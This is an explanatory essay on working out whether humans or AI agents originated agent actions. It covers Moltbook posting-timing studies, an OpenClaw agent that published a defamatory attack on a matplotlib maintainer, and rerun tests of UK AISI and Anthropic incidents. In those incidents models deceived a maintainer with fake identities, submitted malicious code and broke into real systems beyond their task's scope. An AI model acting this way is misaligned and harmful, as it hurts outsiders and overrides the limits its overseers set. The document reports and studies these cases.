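| Close supervision | An official tells an agent to send a formal notice, and it sends the notice | An upload to an internal drive fails and Claude tries to publish the report on a public site; a checker blocks this and asks the user what to do |
| Little supervision | Agents at the company Nuro work overnight to improve set test scores, and engineers review the results in the morning | GenericAgent picks maintenance jobs while the user is away |

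Real cases don't always fit one cell. GenericAgent's makers wrote the trigger and the "patrol" routines the agent drew on, and they ruled out payments, publishing and destructive changes. The idea of doing maintenance came from them, and the agent chose only which jobs to do. Origin also has more than two values, since an idea can come from a stranger's e-mail. Supervision is better split into who could see the act, who could approve it and who could stop it. In the failed upload, software did the first check and a person got involved only afterwards.

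The user and the agent can also make different kinds of decisions within a single task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to attribute each meaningful decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A feature was therefore usually the user's idea, while Claude usually chose the particular commands.

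In the same data, Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made most of the planning decisions, and about 8 when the user made most of the execution decisions. An agent that decides more for itself also tends to work longer between messages, which may be why people easily confuse the two.

### Who proved the theorem

Mathematicians have to make the same distinctions when they assign credit for a proof. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), from a Google DeepMind team led by a different Feng, proposes a grading system. A result gets an H if the core mathematics is human, a C if the human and the AI each contributed something essential, and an A if the AI produced the core without essential human intervention. A number from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (landmark) rates the result's importance.

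They gave an A2, meaning autonomous and publishable, to a paper on eigenweights, constants that arise in arithmetic geometry. Their agent, Aletheia, produced all the mathematics. The paper's "interaction card", a short table of who contributed what, lists three prompts from humans, which asked about groups of type A, then type C, then type D. People also wrote the final text. A paper can therefore be graded autonomous even when a human chose the problem.

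The grade C covers quite different collaborations. For a paper on independent sets in graphs, Aletheia supplied the strategy and two mathematicians worked out the proof. For a paper generalising a problem of Paul Erdős, people asked a model for a "meaningful, interesting generalization", then extended its proposal and proved the result. Both papers received a C2, and only the interaction cards show where each idea came from.

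People also sort the agent's results afterwards. Aletheia attempted 700 Erdős problems and returned 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that human graders could clearly mark right or wrong, 63 were technically correct, and only 13 answered the question as Erdős had meant it. This sorting belongs in the record too, because a reader who sees only the successes may think the agent was far more reliable than it was.

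First Proof is a set of ten research problems that mathematicians released in February 2026. Two companies' attempts at it show how much records of supervision can differ. DeepMind pasted in the problem statements unchanged and used a fixed prompt to check and extract the answers. At OpenAI, people interacted with the models by hand, and the company later added an appendix of examples that "aim to simulate" those exchanges. The examples give some idea of how people helped, but readers can't use them to count the actual interventions.

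In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI told Engadget that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), so people did little steering during the work.

The results came from attempts at about 4,000 problems posed by OpenAI, according to Liu (2026) in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. The company therefore chose the problems, and the model probably came up with the idea for each proof. This is uncertain because only ten of the proofs came with the prompts used, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math*. Outsiders can't check whether the prompts for the other proofs contained hints.

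OpenAI credited the manuscripts to itself and named no human authors. Liu recounts that when L. Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November, he said he had found it working with Claude. Neither credit shows how many prompts a person wrote or what was in them.

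## Finding out what the human did: timing, logs, text and testimony

When nobody has published an agent's prompts, an investigator has to infer what the human did from other evidence, usually the timing and wording of the agent's posts, any files or logs that come to light, and anything the operator is willing to say. In February 2026 researchers tried this on tens of thousands of Moltbook agents, relying mostly on timing. That same month Scott Shambaugh tried it on a single agent, MJ Rathbun, which had published an attack on him.

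### Who could post on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 with a rule that only agents could post. Within days, the agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and calling for the end of humanity. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that many of the most popular posts about the site on X were fake, including one in which an agent seemed to publish its operator's credit card details. It therefore helps to check that a Moltbook post exists before asking who was behind it.

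Real posts were hard to attribute because people could get around Moltbook's agents-only rule. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes several early investigations. Wiz, a security company, found the site's database open to anyone, with about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that a person could post directly as any agent. The Network Contagion Research Institute judged it "fundamentally ambiguous" which posts came from humans. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) nevertheless assumes the rule held, starting from the premise that "there are no human users in the interaction loop".

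### Measuring how regularly an agent posts

Li of Tsinghua University (not the Li who wrote the clinical-trial benchmark) thought that timing could resolve the ambiguity. Moltbook's instructions told agents to check the site no more than once every four hours, so an agent should post at fairly even intervals if nobody interferes. A person who prompts it at irregular times will make those intervals uneven.

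The study measures this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the mean gap. Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare an agent that posts hourly with one that posts daily.

Suppose an agent posts five times, with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The mean gap is 4 hours. The gaps differ from it by 0, 0, 1 and −1, the squares of those differences average 0.5, and the square root of 0.5 is about 0.71. Dividing that by the mean gives a coefficient of variation of about 0.18.

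A second agent has gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 1 and 14.5 hours. The mean is again 4 hours, but the long gap raises the standard deviation to about 6.1 and the coefficient to about 1.5. The operator may have spent an evening prompting the agent and come back the next day, or the agent may have posted by itself until somebody closed the laptop.

Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over fourteen days and scored the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times.

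| Coefficient of variation | Label | Share of scored agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

The last figure is a share of agents, not of activity, and it leaves out the 82% of agents that posted too rarely to score. Shambaugh later cited it on The Shamblog as an estimate that 54% of Moltbook activity came from humans "masquerading as bots", though he added that it was unclear what this covered. But an operator who tells an agent to post something is not pretending to be an agent.

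### Problems with the cut-offs

The cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.0 are choices. The median score was 1.08, so a large group of agents sits close to the upper cut-off. If the human-influenced category began at 2.0, it would contain 16.9% of scored agents instead of 54.8%. Li moved the cut-offs by 0.1 in each direction and reports that the patterns held. But the study acknowledges that nobody had a set of posts known to be prompted or unprompted, which would be needed to place the cut-offs correctly.

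The upper line does have a meaning in statistics. An agent that was equally likely to post at any moment, regardless of when it last posted, would score about 1. A score well above 1 means that the posts come in bursts, which both humans and software produce. *Form Without Function* (2026) pooled 545,833 gaps between actions by the 100 most active agents on Moltbook and found far more short gaps than random timing would produce, with a sharp spike below one second. It attributes this to batches, scripts or coordinated bursts.

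A script that posts five items in ten seconds and then waits until the next day would score as human-influenced. Li discards gaps of less than a second and ignores comments, which removes the most extreme cases, but a script that pauses for two seconds between posts would still score that way. Li also describes a cluster of 118 identical posts offering "Karma for Karma", all from agents in the study's most irregular category. A person probably set that up, so the label may be correct, but the irregular timing is unlikely to come from someone typing the posts at odd hours.

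Agents can also post irregularly for ordinary reasons. *Autoreflection* lists several: another user mentions the agent and wakes it, the site limits its requests and it has to retry, the laptop shuts down, or the operator runs out of paid usage. An agent that checks the site on schedule may also find no reason to reply. *Autoreflection* concludes that regular timing can be conclusive, while irregular timing is only evidence.

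That seems right if the question is whether a timer was running, but it doesn't help with who chose the topic. Wilson and colleagues ran agents that woke every 20 minutes to follow the researchers' checklist. If such an agent posted regularly, the method would label it autonomous, even though people had chosen its instructions. When a server problem or a usage limit interrupted a session, the researchers restarted it by hand, sometimes at a different pace, which disturbed the timing without changing the instructions.

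The method also assumes a doubtful schedule. Agents labeled autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but an agent that checks the site every four hours checks it only six times a day. Posting twice per check would make the gaps uneven and raise the score, so many of these agents were probably on a faster timer, set by an operator or by somebody's default settings.

Li checked the timing labels against two other kinds of evidence. The first was signs of promotion, task completion and exaggerated "as an AI" language in the posts. The second was the Twitter accounts of the agents' owners, since throwaway accounts might be a sign of manipulation. Neither matched the timing labels. The strength of association was 0.04 for both, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match).

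The study takes this as a sign that timing and content capture different kinds of human influence. That could be true, since an operator can put advertisements on a timer. But the result also means that neither test confirmed the labels, and the study relies mainly on an accident to confirm them.

### The outage as a check

After Wiz found the open database, Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's login. When it came back on February 3, operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents posting in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. On this account, people who were actively using their agents noticed the site was back, while agents on timers had to wait for their operators to check.

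Every agent needed a person to reconnect it, so an early return mostly shows that the operator was paying attention. An attentive operator might dictate every post or just enjoy seeing what the agent comes up with.

The study also reports a result that contradicts the reset. Between February 3 and 6, it counts 47.9% of active agents as autonomous, far more than before the outage. The study attributes this to timer-driven agents, which needed no reconfiguration and resumed before human operators did. A shorter period can also make agents look more regular than they are. Extending the study from ten days to fourteen lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points, before new arrivals made up most of the difference.

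The outage is also a weak check because its dates are inconsistent. Li describes a 44-hour outage but says it started at 17:35 on January 31 and ended at 13:25 on February 3, which is nearly 68 hours. Counting back 44 hours from the restart gives a start on the evening of February 1. In both cases the site was down for all of February 2, yet the study counts 101 comments from that day by four busy accounts, and *Autoreflection* quotes a post from the same day. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks, with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

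### Where six viral stories began

Li also traced six of the site's best-known themes to the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords. Li then scored the agent that posted each one and compared how common each theme was before and after the outage.

| Theme | First agent's timing | Fall after the outage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
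| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" stories | No score | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | No score | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

The study emphasises that none of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the first agents had a score, and 15.3% of all scored agents counted as autonomous. Four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time and at least three irregular ones about 39% of the time. The timing of the four scored agents is therefore roughly what one would expect by chance.

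The fall after the outage is not much better as evidence. Li counts any theme that fell by more than half as human-seeded, unless the site itself had suggested it. Li classified hostility to humans as human-seeded by this rule, even though the theme's first agent had an unclear score of 0.88. But all six themes became less common, and "my human" stories fell further than three of the themes Li counts as human-seeded. Li attributes that decline to a disruption to the site's own topic suggestions. Fading novelty might explain some of the others.

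The verdict on "my human" stories is the most convincing because it is based on Moltbook's instruction file, which instructed agents to "share something you helped your human with today". Anyone can compare that line with the posts and see where the idea probably came from, without making assumptions about timing.

Keyword searches can also pick out the wrong post. The supposed origin of the consciousness theme was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considered it consistent with careful human composition, but language models can easily write such posts. An agent called Dominus probably wrote it, since *Autoreflection* mentions an early Dominus post titled "Error Correction is Everywhere".

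That same night, according to *Autoreflection*, Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. If the identification is right, one study attributes this agent's activity to a human and the other to a machine. Both could be correct, since software obviously produced the comments but a person could still have given it the topic.

### What very fast posting rules out

*Autoreflection* uses such speeds to select agents for closer study. Its most extreme example is Eudaemon_0, which published comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart, faster than anyone could type them. According to the paper, signatures of this kind "rule out human puppeteering".

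Li found gaps of the same order in four accounts that had written 32.4% of the comments collected up to February 5. Li drew nearly the opposite conclusion, taking the timing as evidence that one person was running all four accounts from a script. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. Within each account, the median gap between comments was a tenth of a second or less. Almost all of this activity took place on one day.

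If comments appear less than a second apart, nobody is typing each one as it appears. But somebody could still have written the text in advance, told the agent to comment on everything, or given it a persona that makes it talkative. Eudaemon_0 may well have chosen its own subjects, but finding out would require reading its instructions.

### Spontaneous religion

In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied many of the same days on Moltbook and reported that agents "spontaneously" developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. They counted keywords and found 99,952 mentions of governance. There were 50 forums about religion, and the best known, for Crustafarianism, had 153 posts and 51 subscribers.

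Those numbers show what agents wrote about, but not who brought it up. The study seems to use "spontaneously" to mean that the site had not given agents roles or a hierarchy. An operator could still have told an agent to found a church.

Other results in the same paper make the word harder to defend. Activity peaked during North American and European business hours. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as indirect evidence that people were running most of the agents interactively. They also found signs of coordination among 3,734 agents (13.7%). One operation posted the same cryptocurrency text 2,411 times under 136 names.

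The daily cycle is also weak evidence, because an agent running on a laptop stops when its owner shuts the lid. But a paper that says people probably control most agents needs more evidence than keyword counts to call those agents' religions spontaneous.

The first Crustafarian post announced that the Church of Molt was open and had 63 "Prophet seats" left. Li sees human humour in this, and a human may have suggested it. Other agents could then have joined without anybody telling them to. Agents also respond to influences other than their operators' instructions. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), a review of work on the site, cites studies in which agents drifted from their assigned personas towards whatever attracted upvotes. The founding of the church and its spread therefore need separate classifications, and neither Li nor Zhang and colleagues had the prompts needed to make them.

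Platformer argued more modestly that it can be impossible to tell whether a person heavily influenced a particular post, but that the volume of posts suggests software generated much of the site. The timing studies support this and also show that many agents did not post on a steady schedule, but they don't justify a figure for how many agents acted on their own ideas.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

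With a single agent, an investigator can look at more than timestamps. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires any new contribution to involve a human who understands the code. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to make the library faster, and Shambaugh closed the request.

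The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information. The article accused him of prejudice, attributed his decision to insecurity, and presented invented details as fact. A second post advised readers to "Fight back". The agent later posted an apology.

On February 12, in his first account on The Shamblog, Shambaugh wrote that "more than likely there was no human telling the AI to do this". He was then relying mostly on how people use OpenClaw, which is to start an agent and come back a week later to see what it has done. That pattern is a reasonable starting assumption but not evidence about this particular agent.

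### Fifty-nine hours of activity

A reader named Robert Lehmann then showed Shambaugh how to extract the agent's public activity from GitHub, the site where programmers share code. The record, which Shambaugh described on The Shamblog, shows activity at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent published the attack eight hours into this 59-hour stretch, which also includes the rejected request and the apology.

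Shambaugh considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. It is good evidence that software was doing the work, since a person would have needed sleep, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone ordered the article. If the operator had sent one angry message in the seventh hour, the public record would look the same, because GitHub logged what the agent did there but not what its operator sent it.

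He also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, but much of it responded to other people, so he thought the plot mostly reflected when American users were awake. The daily cycle on Moltbook is hard to interpret for the same reason.

### The wording and the persona file

The attack and the agent's other blog posts had many usual marks of AI writing, such as frequent dashes, bold text, lists and short leading questions. The operator later published a statement that rambled and had spelling mistakes. Shambaugh noticed that it also used curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts used straight ones, which suggested that someone had written the statement in a word processor and pasted it in. These differences make it likely that a model wrote the attack and a person wrote the statement, but they don't show what the person had asked the model to write.

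The operator also released the agent's persona file, SOUL.md. It begins, "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" It tells the agent to have strong opinions, call things out, support free speech, and not let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it tells the agent not to be an asshole.

The file contains no instruction to attack anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The Shamblog calls it strikingly ordinary, though Shambaugh thought it easy to see how such lines could lead to a rant. Judging by the experiments on personas, the file probably explains the article's tone better than it explains the decision to publish one.

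It is harder to say who wrote the file. "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment" look like human mistakes, but other lines read like AI text. Some of those lines roughly fit the instructions in OpenClaw's ready-made prompt for rewriting SOUL.md, so the operator may have pasted in that prompt and let the agent write the rest.

Another small clue is that in the copy on The Shamblog, the passage beginning "Don't stand down" has curly apostrophes, while the rest of the file has straight ones. By Shambaugh's reasoning about the operator's statement, someone may have written that passage elsewhere and pasted it in. But the copy in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* has straight apostrophes throughout. Only the original file would be of much use, because republishing a file can erase this kind of trace and could presumably introduce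 it as well.

The agent had published its own copy of SOUL.md in a post about its configuration. The two copies match, except that the agent's lacks the last several lines. Shambaugh counts the match as evidence that the file is genuine, but the evidence is weaker because the operator had access to the blog where both copies appeared.

### The operator's account

Operators don't always want to explain themselves. Astral Codex Ten reports that when someone asked the person behind one Moltbook agent whether its story was true, he answered, "We don't talk about it." MJ Rathbun's operator said much more, but anonymously and only after six days.

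According to the statement, which The Shamblog quotes at length, the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent's job was to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator also told it to set up timers for most of this work and to blog frequently about what it was doing and how people on GitHub responded.

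From then on the operator mostly sent short messages, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported complaints, the operator wrote, "you should act more professional".

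Some of this testimony is more believable because it is unflattering. A person inventing a defence would probably leave out having told the agent not to ask. But the denial is easy to make, and someone who had ordered the attack would have good reason to make it.

The operator also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which, taken literally, is an admission of directing the agent. The sentence stands between two denials, so the operator almost certainly left out a "not", but an investigator would want to ask.

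The agent's own remarks are less useful. In a GitHub comment, it said its operator had told it after the attack not to waste effort arguing with maintainers. This matches the operator's account, but the same comment named MJ, the agent itself, as the one that had deployed it and given the guidance. Shambaugh thought the comment was too confused to rely on much. An agent may fill gaps in its records with something plausible.

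If the operator's account is true, the operator's instructions still helped produce the article. The standing order for the agent to blog about its work and its dealings on GitHub made some post about the rejection likely, and the persona file encouraged a belligerent one. The instruction "You respond, dont ask me" didn't affect the content, but it removed the point at which a person might have stopped the article. The agent decided to attack Shambaugh personally, did the research and made the false claims.

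### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh set out three explanations on The Shamblog and gave odds for each.

| What happened | Odds | Some of his evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction, review or approval | 75% | It worked through the night and too fast for a person; it apologised and attacked nobody else; the operator denied involvement |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it happening and approved | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent throughout, waited six days, and may have wanted attention |
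| A person wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat, posing as an agent | 5% | No attack like this had happened before; many Moltbook agents appeared to have humans behind them |

The speed, the AI-sounding prose and the 59 hours of activity all make the last explanation, that a person did the work by hand, unlikely. But they don't help us choose between the first two explanations, because an agent would carry out an operator's order to attack at the same speed and in the same style.

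That choice depends on weaker evidence. Shambaugh argued that a troll would not have let the agent apologise, and that nobody had much reason to expect the story to go viral. These are fair points against the idea that the operator wanted amusement or fame, but they count less against the idea that the operator lost their temper. Someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading, and profit would be a motive, though Shambaugh suspected unrelated opportunists. One reader thought the attack differed too much in tone from the rest of the blog, and suspected that the operator was role-playing through the agent. Putting the odds at nearly four to one against the operator having ordered the attack therefore requires a fair amount of trust in the operator.

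The second explanation also combines two cases. The operator may have ordered the attack, and so been its origin, or may have watched the agent write it and done nothing, which would only be a failure of supervision. Separate odds for each case would help.

Shambaugh split the first explanation into two versions: either the operator wrote a combative persona file, or the agent made the file combative by editing it over time. The spelling mistakes support the first version, and the operator had a reason to play down their own part. The file also kept OpenClaw's default instruction to tell the user about any change. The second version is supported by the file's default invitation for the agent to revise it, and by some lines that look AI-written. The operator also said they did not know when "Don't stand down" and the line on free speech were added, and the agent had spent time on Moltbook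 early on.

He did not give separate odds for the two versions. He thought the truth was somewhere between them, and that the operator wrote several lines, the agent changed and added others, and the operator monitored the result only loosely. The misspelled lines make it unlikely that the agent wrote the whole file itself.

Shambaugh also argued that the exact answer doesn't matter much to the public, because either way it has become easy to produce a personal attack that is hard to trace. That is true for potential victims, but the answer matters more to anyone deciding who is liable or whether the model itself has a problem.

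### What would have settled it

The most useful missing evidence is the log of messages sent to the agent between the rejection and the article. Any order to attack Shambaugh would be in it. A complete log with no such order would almost rule one out, but the copy would have to come from someone other than the operator, who could have deleted a message. The company whose model generated the article may have had the full request, including the persona file, the memory and any recent messages. Because the operator rotated providers, no company would have had the agent's whole history, but one provider's record might have covered the hours between the rejection and the article.

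Shambaugh asked publicly for the history of the SOUL.md file, but that might not have been enough. An operator and an agent can both save changes to the same file on the same machine, so dates alone would not show which of them made an edit. Investigators would also need the agent's log of tool calls. If the log showed that the agent wrote "Don't stand down" into the file, they would then need to check what it had just read.

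He also asked anyone claiming to be the operator to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This is a good way for operators to prove they control an agent without giving their names. The statement on the agent's blog already showed that its author could publish there, but control of the account doesn't show that the story is true.

If the model's full input had been saved, a researcher could also have rerun the model with and without the combative lines to see how often an attack followed.

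Most of this is cheap to save in advance and almost impossible to reconstruct later. Anyone running an agent that can act in public should keep:

- what started each run, whether a timer, a mention by another user or a message from the operator. On Moltbook, this one entry would have been worth more than two weeks of timestamps;
- every message a person sent the agent, with the sender and time, including short ones like "respond how you want";
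- the complete text the model received before each public act, along with the name of the model;
- every tool call and its result, so that a stranger's web page or e-mail shows up as a possible source of the idea;
- each change to the persona, memory and schedule files, with the old wording and a note of whether a person or the agent made it;
- the approval settings at the time, and who read, edited or approved the result before it went out;
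- a copy of all this somewhere that neither the operator nor the agent can edit.

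## Testing how much the human's input caused

MJ Rathbun's persona file contained the line "Don't stand down", and the agent attacked Scott Shambaugh. A researcher can confirm both facts from a log but can't tell from it whether the agent would have attacked him without that line. To find out, the researcher would need to run the model again from a chosen point with one input changed and see whether the act still occurs. This is called a rerun test, or resampling.

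### How a rerun test works

Suppose Marta's agent posted its hostile review while its SOUL.md file contained the line about never letting a slight pass. She saved everything the model received that day, so she can test how much the line mattered:

1. She picks a point in the record, such as the arrival of the restaurant's e-mail.
2. She makes two copies of what the model had received by then and deletes the line from one of them. In another case she might change an instruction, the stated limits of the task, or the evidence that a target is real.
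3. She runs the same model many times from each copy, with simulated tools so that no more reviews reach the public.
4. She counts how often a hostile review appears in each set of runs.

The rate at which the agent posts the review is p1 with the line and p0 without it. In a hypothetical example, the agent posts the review in 40 of 100 runs with the line and in 10 of 100 without it.

The difference, p1 − p0, is 40% − 10% = 30 percentage points, so keeping the line in the file adds about 30 hostile reviews per hundred such afternoons.

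With the line in place, 40 runs in 100 produce a review, and 10 of those would have produced one anyway. The share of reviews due to the line is therefore (p1 − p0)/p1, or 30/40 = 75%. If a review appeared in a particular run, there is about a 75% chance that it would not have appeared without the line.

Marta can use the difference to decide whether to keep the line, and the share to help explain a review that has already happened. The two measures can differ widely. An input that raises the rate of an act from 0% to 2% makes a difference of two points but accounts for every occurrence, while one that raises it from 90% to 100% makes a difference of ten points but accounts for a tenth of the occurrences.

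The 75% figure assumes that the two sets of runs differ only in the line, that the reruns resemble the original afternoon, and that whoever counts the reviews applies the same standard to both sets. It also assumes that the line never prevents a review. If it sometimes does, fewer than ten of the 40 reviews would have appeared anyway, and the true share is higher than 75%. With 100 runs in each set, chance also leaves a plausible range of 19 to 41 points for the difference and 53% to 87% for the share.

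Where the reruns start also affects the result. If Marta starts them just before the agent posts, the agent may already have drafted an angry review influenced by the line. Deleting the line then would make it look less important than it was.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests what attackers could do with advanced models. In July 2026 it ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. Each agent had to break in and find a protected piece of data, an exercise known as capture the flag. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, in ten of the runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took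 the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort, so they were not 19 independent decisions. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what it had left behind, so they got part of the idea from another agent.

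The institute was the operator. Its staff set the task, left internet access open because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Their instructions put a few machines in the test's own infrastructure off limits but did not rule out targeting outsiders or deceiving people. UK AISI explains that such rules had not clearly been necessary with models trained to behave well.

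Some prompts also mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, so the agent could not solve the task within the rules. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of ten runs with this mistake, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). That network was part of the simulation, so the figure doesn't count attacks on outsiders. UK AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules, but it adds that some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake can't explain all of the misbehaviour.

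Supervision was loose when the actions took place, between July 25 and 28, and nobody was using a monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran. On the morning of July 28, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff shut down all the runs within an hour.

No agent could have reached the maintainer without internet access, so the formula gives open access a 100% share of the attacks. That doesn't mean the institute asked for the attacks. Several inputs can each be necessary for the same act, so their shares can add up to far more than 100%. A share measures how much an act depended on an input and shouldn't be read as a portion of the blame.

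The institute later changed several of its own inputs. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests. It resumed most of the paused tests around the start of October.

### "Without specific prompting"

UK AISI wrote that it had never before seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting". It also wrote that the agent acted "to complete the task it had been set". These statements are compatible because the first is about the deception and the second is about the goal. Somebody told Mythos 5 to find the flag, and it deceived people to do that, though nobody had told it to invent people or pressure a maintainer.

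On the seven-point range, this is goal framing, not a strictly unprompted action. It resembles the case of the clinical-trial agent that falsified lab results to meet its quota, although some of the institute's agents had a legitimate way to reach their goal.

The Record reported that Mythos 5 "decided on its own" to pursue the attack. This fairly describes how the model chose its means, but a reader could easily think the model also chose the goal. A later post, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), is clearer. It describes systems that misbehaved "despite being prompted only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation", so the reader knows what the human asked for.

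### Rerunning the attack with more warnings

In October the institute published a set of reruns in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The reruns tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had received better evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

When an agent's record grows too long for its model, the software has the model summarize it and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. It referred to the people involved as "personas", so the researchers first replaced such misleading words with neutral ones. They then made as many as 16 clarifying edits, such as adding that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise or that the attack would affect real people.

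They ran each model 25 times at each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, or 225 runs per model. Each run could last up to 50 turns. Another model made up the results of the agent's tool calls, so nothing reached the internet.

Adding clarifications had little or no effect on how often Mythos 5 continued the attack. It did so in all 25 runs with the full set. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer correctly, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would cause harm.

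A direct prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. If leaving out the prohibition counts as the human's input, p1 is 100% and p0 is 12%, so the difference is 88 points and the share is 88%. With so few runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

This result doesn't show that a rule in the original prompt would have prevented 88% of the attacks. The added section named two maintainers, whom the institute could not have known about in advance, and told the agent to undo anything it had already done to them. One of the 16 clarifications had already placed both of them outside the authorised targets, and the model attacked anyway. A general rule against targeting outsiders might have been less effective than the specific prohibition, or more effective because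 the model would have read it before choosing a plan.

The system prompt, the standing instructions for the exercise, was another human input. It included the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work", which is ordinary advice for a puzzle but also puts pressure on an agent that has run out of permitted options. The researchers edited the summary but not the system prompt, so how much the line contributed remains untested.

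### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) is a similar investigation of the company's own models. It covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside partner. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. The humans had therefore left out information, as in the UK AISI incident, and had also given the models false information.

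Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed. Another model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's. An internal research model broke into strangers' systems after its assigned target shut down, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run and also broke into an outsider's machine.

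Anthropic reran parts of the first three cases with edited records. The table gives the main results as the percentage of reruns in which the model did what the second column describes.

| Change to the record | Act counted | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7: a registration record shows that the company is years old | Any action against the real company's site | 69% | 67% |
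| Opus 4.7: a notice on the company's system states that access is not permitted | The same | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7: a message from the operator prohibits access | The same | 69% | 0% |
| Mythos 5: tool results contain signs that the internet is real | Actions outside the test environment | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5: the latest message restates the scope of the task | Carrying on | 100% | 10% |
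| Mythos 5: the same reminder appears three turns earlier | Carrying on | 100% | 60% |

Whether Opus 4.7 had permission affected its behavior much more than whether the situation was real. If the missing notice counts as the input, p1 is 69% and p0 is 23%, a difference of 46 points and a share of about two-thirds. Many of the remaining actions only read information. For more intrusive acts, such as changing data or trying to get around a login, the rate fell from 20.8% to 2.1%, a share of about 90%.

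The registration record had little effect, probably because it added nothing new. When asked directly, Opus 4.7 already answered that the company was real 89% of the time. But in 75% of its answers to another question, it claimed to have permission, apparently because it could reach the site from the exercise and the names matched. The model was quite responsive to being told it did not have permission, but an investigator who tested only evidence that the company was real would have concluded that it ignored its instructions and surroundings.

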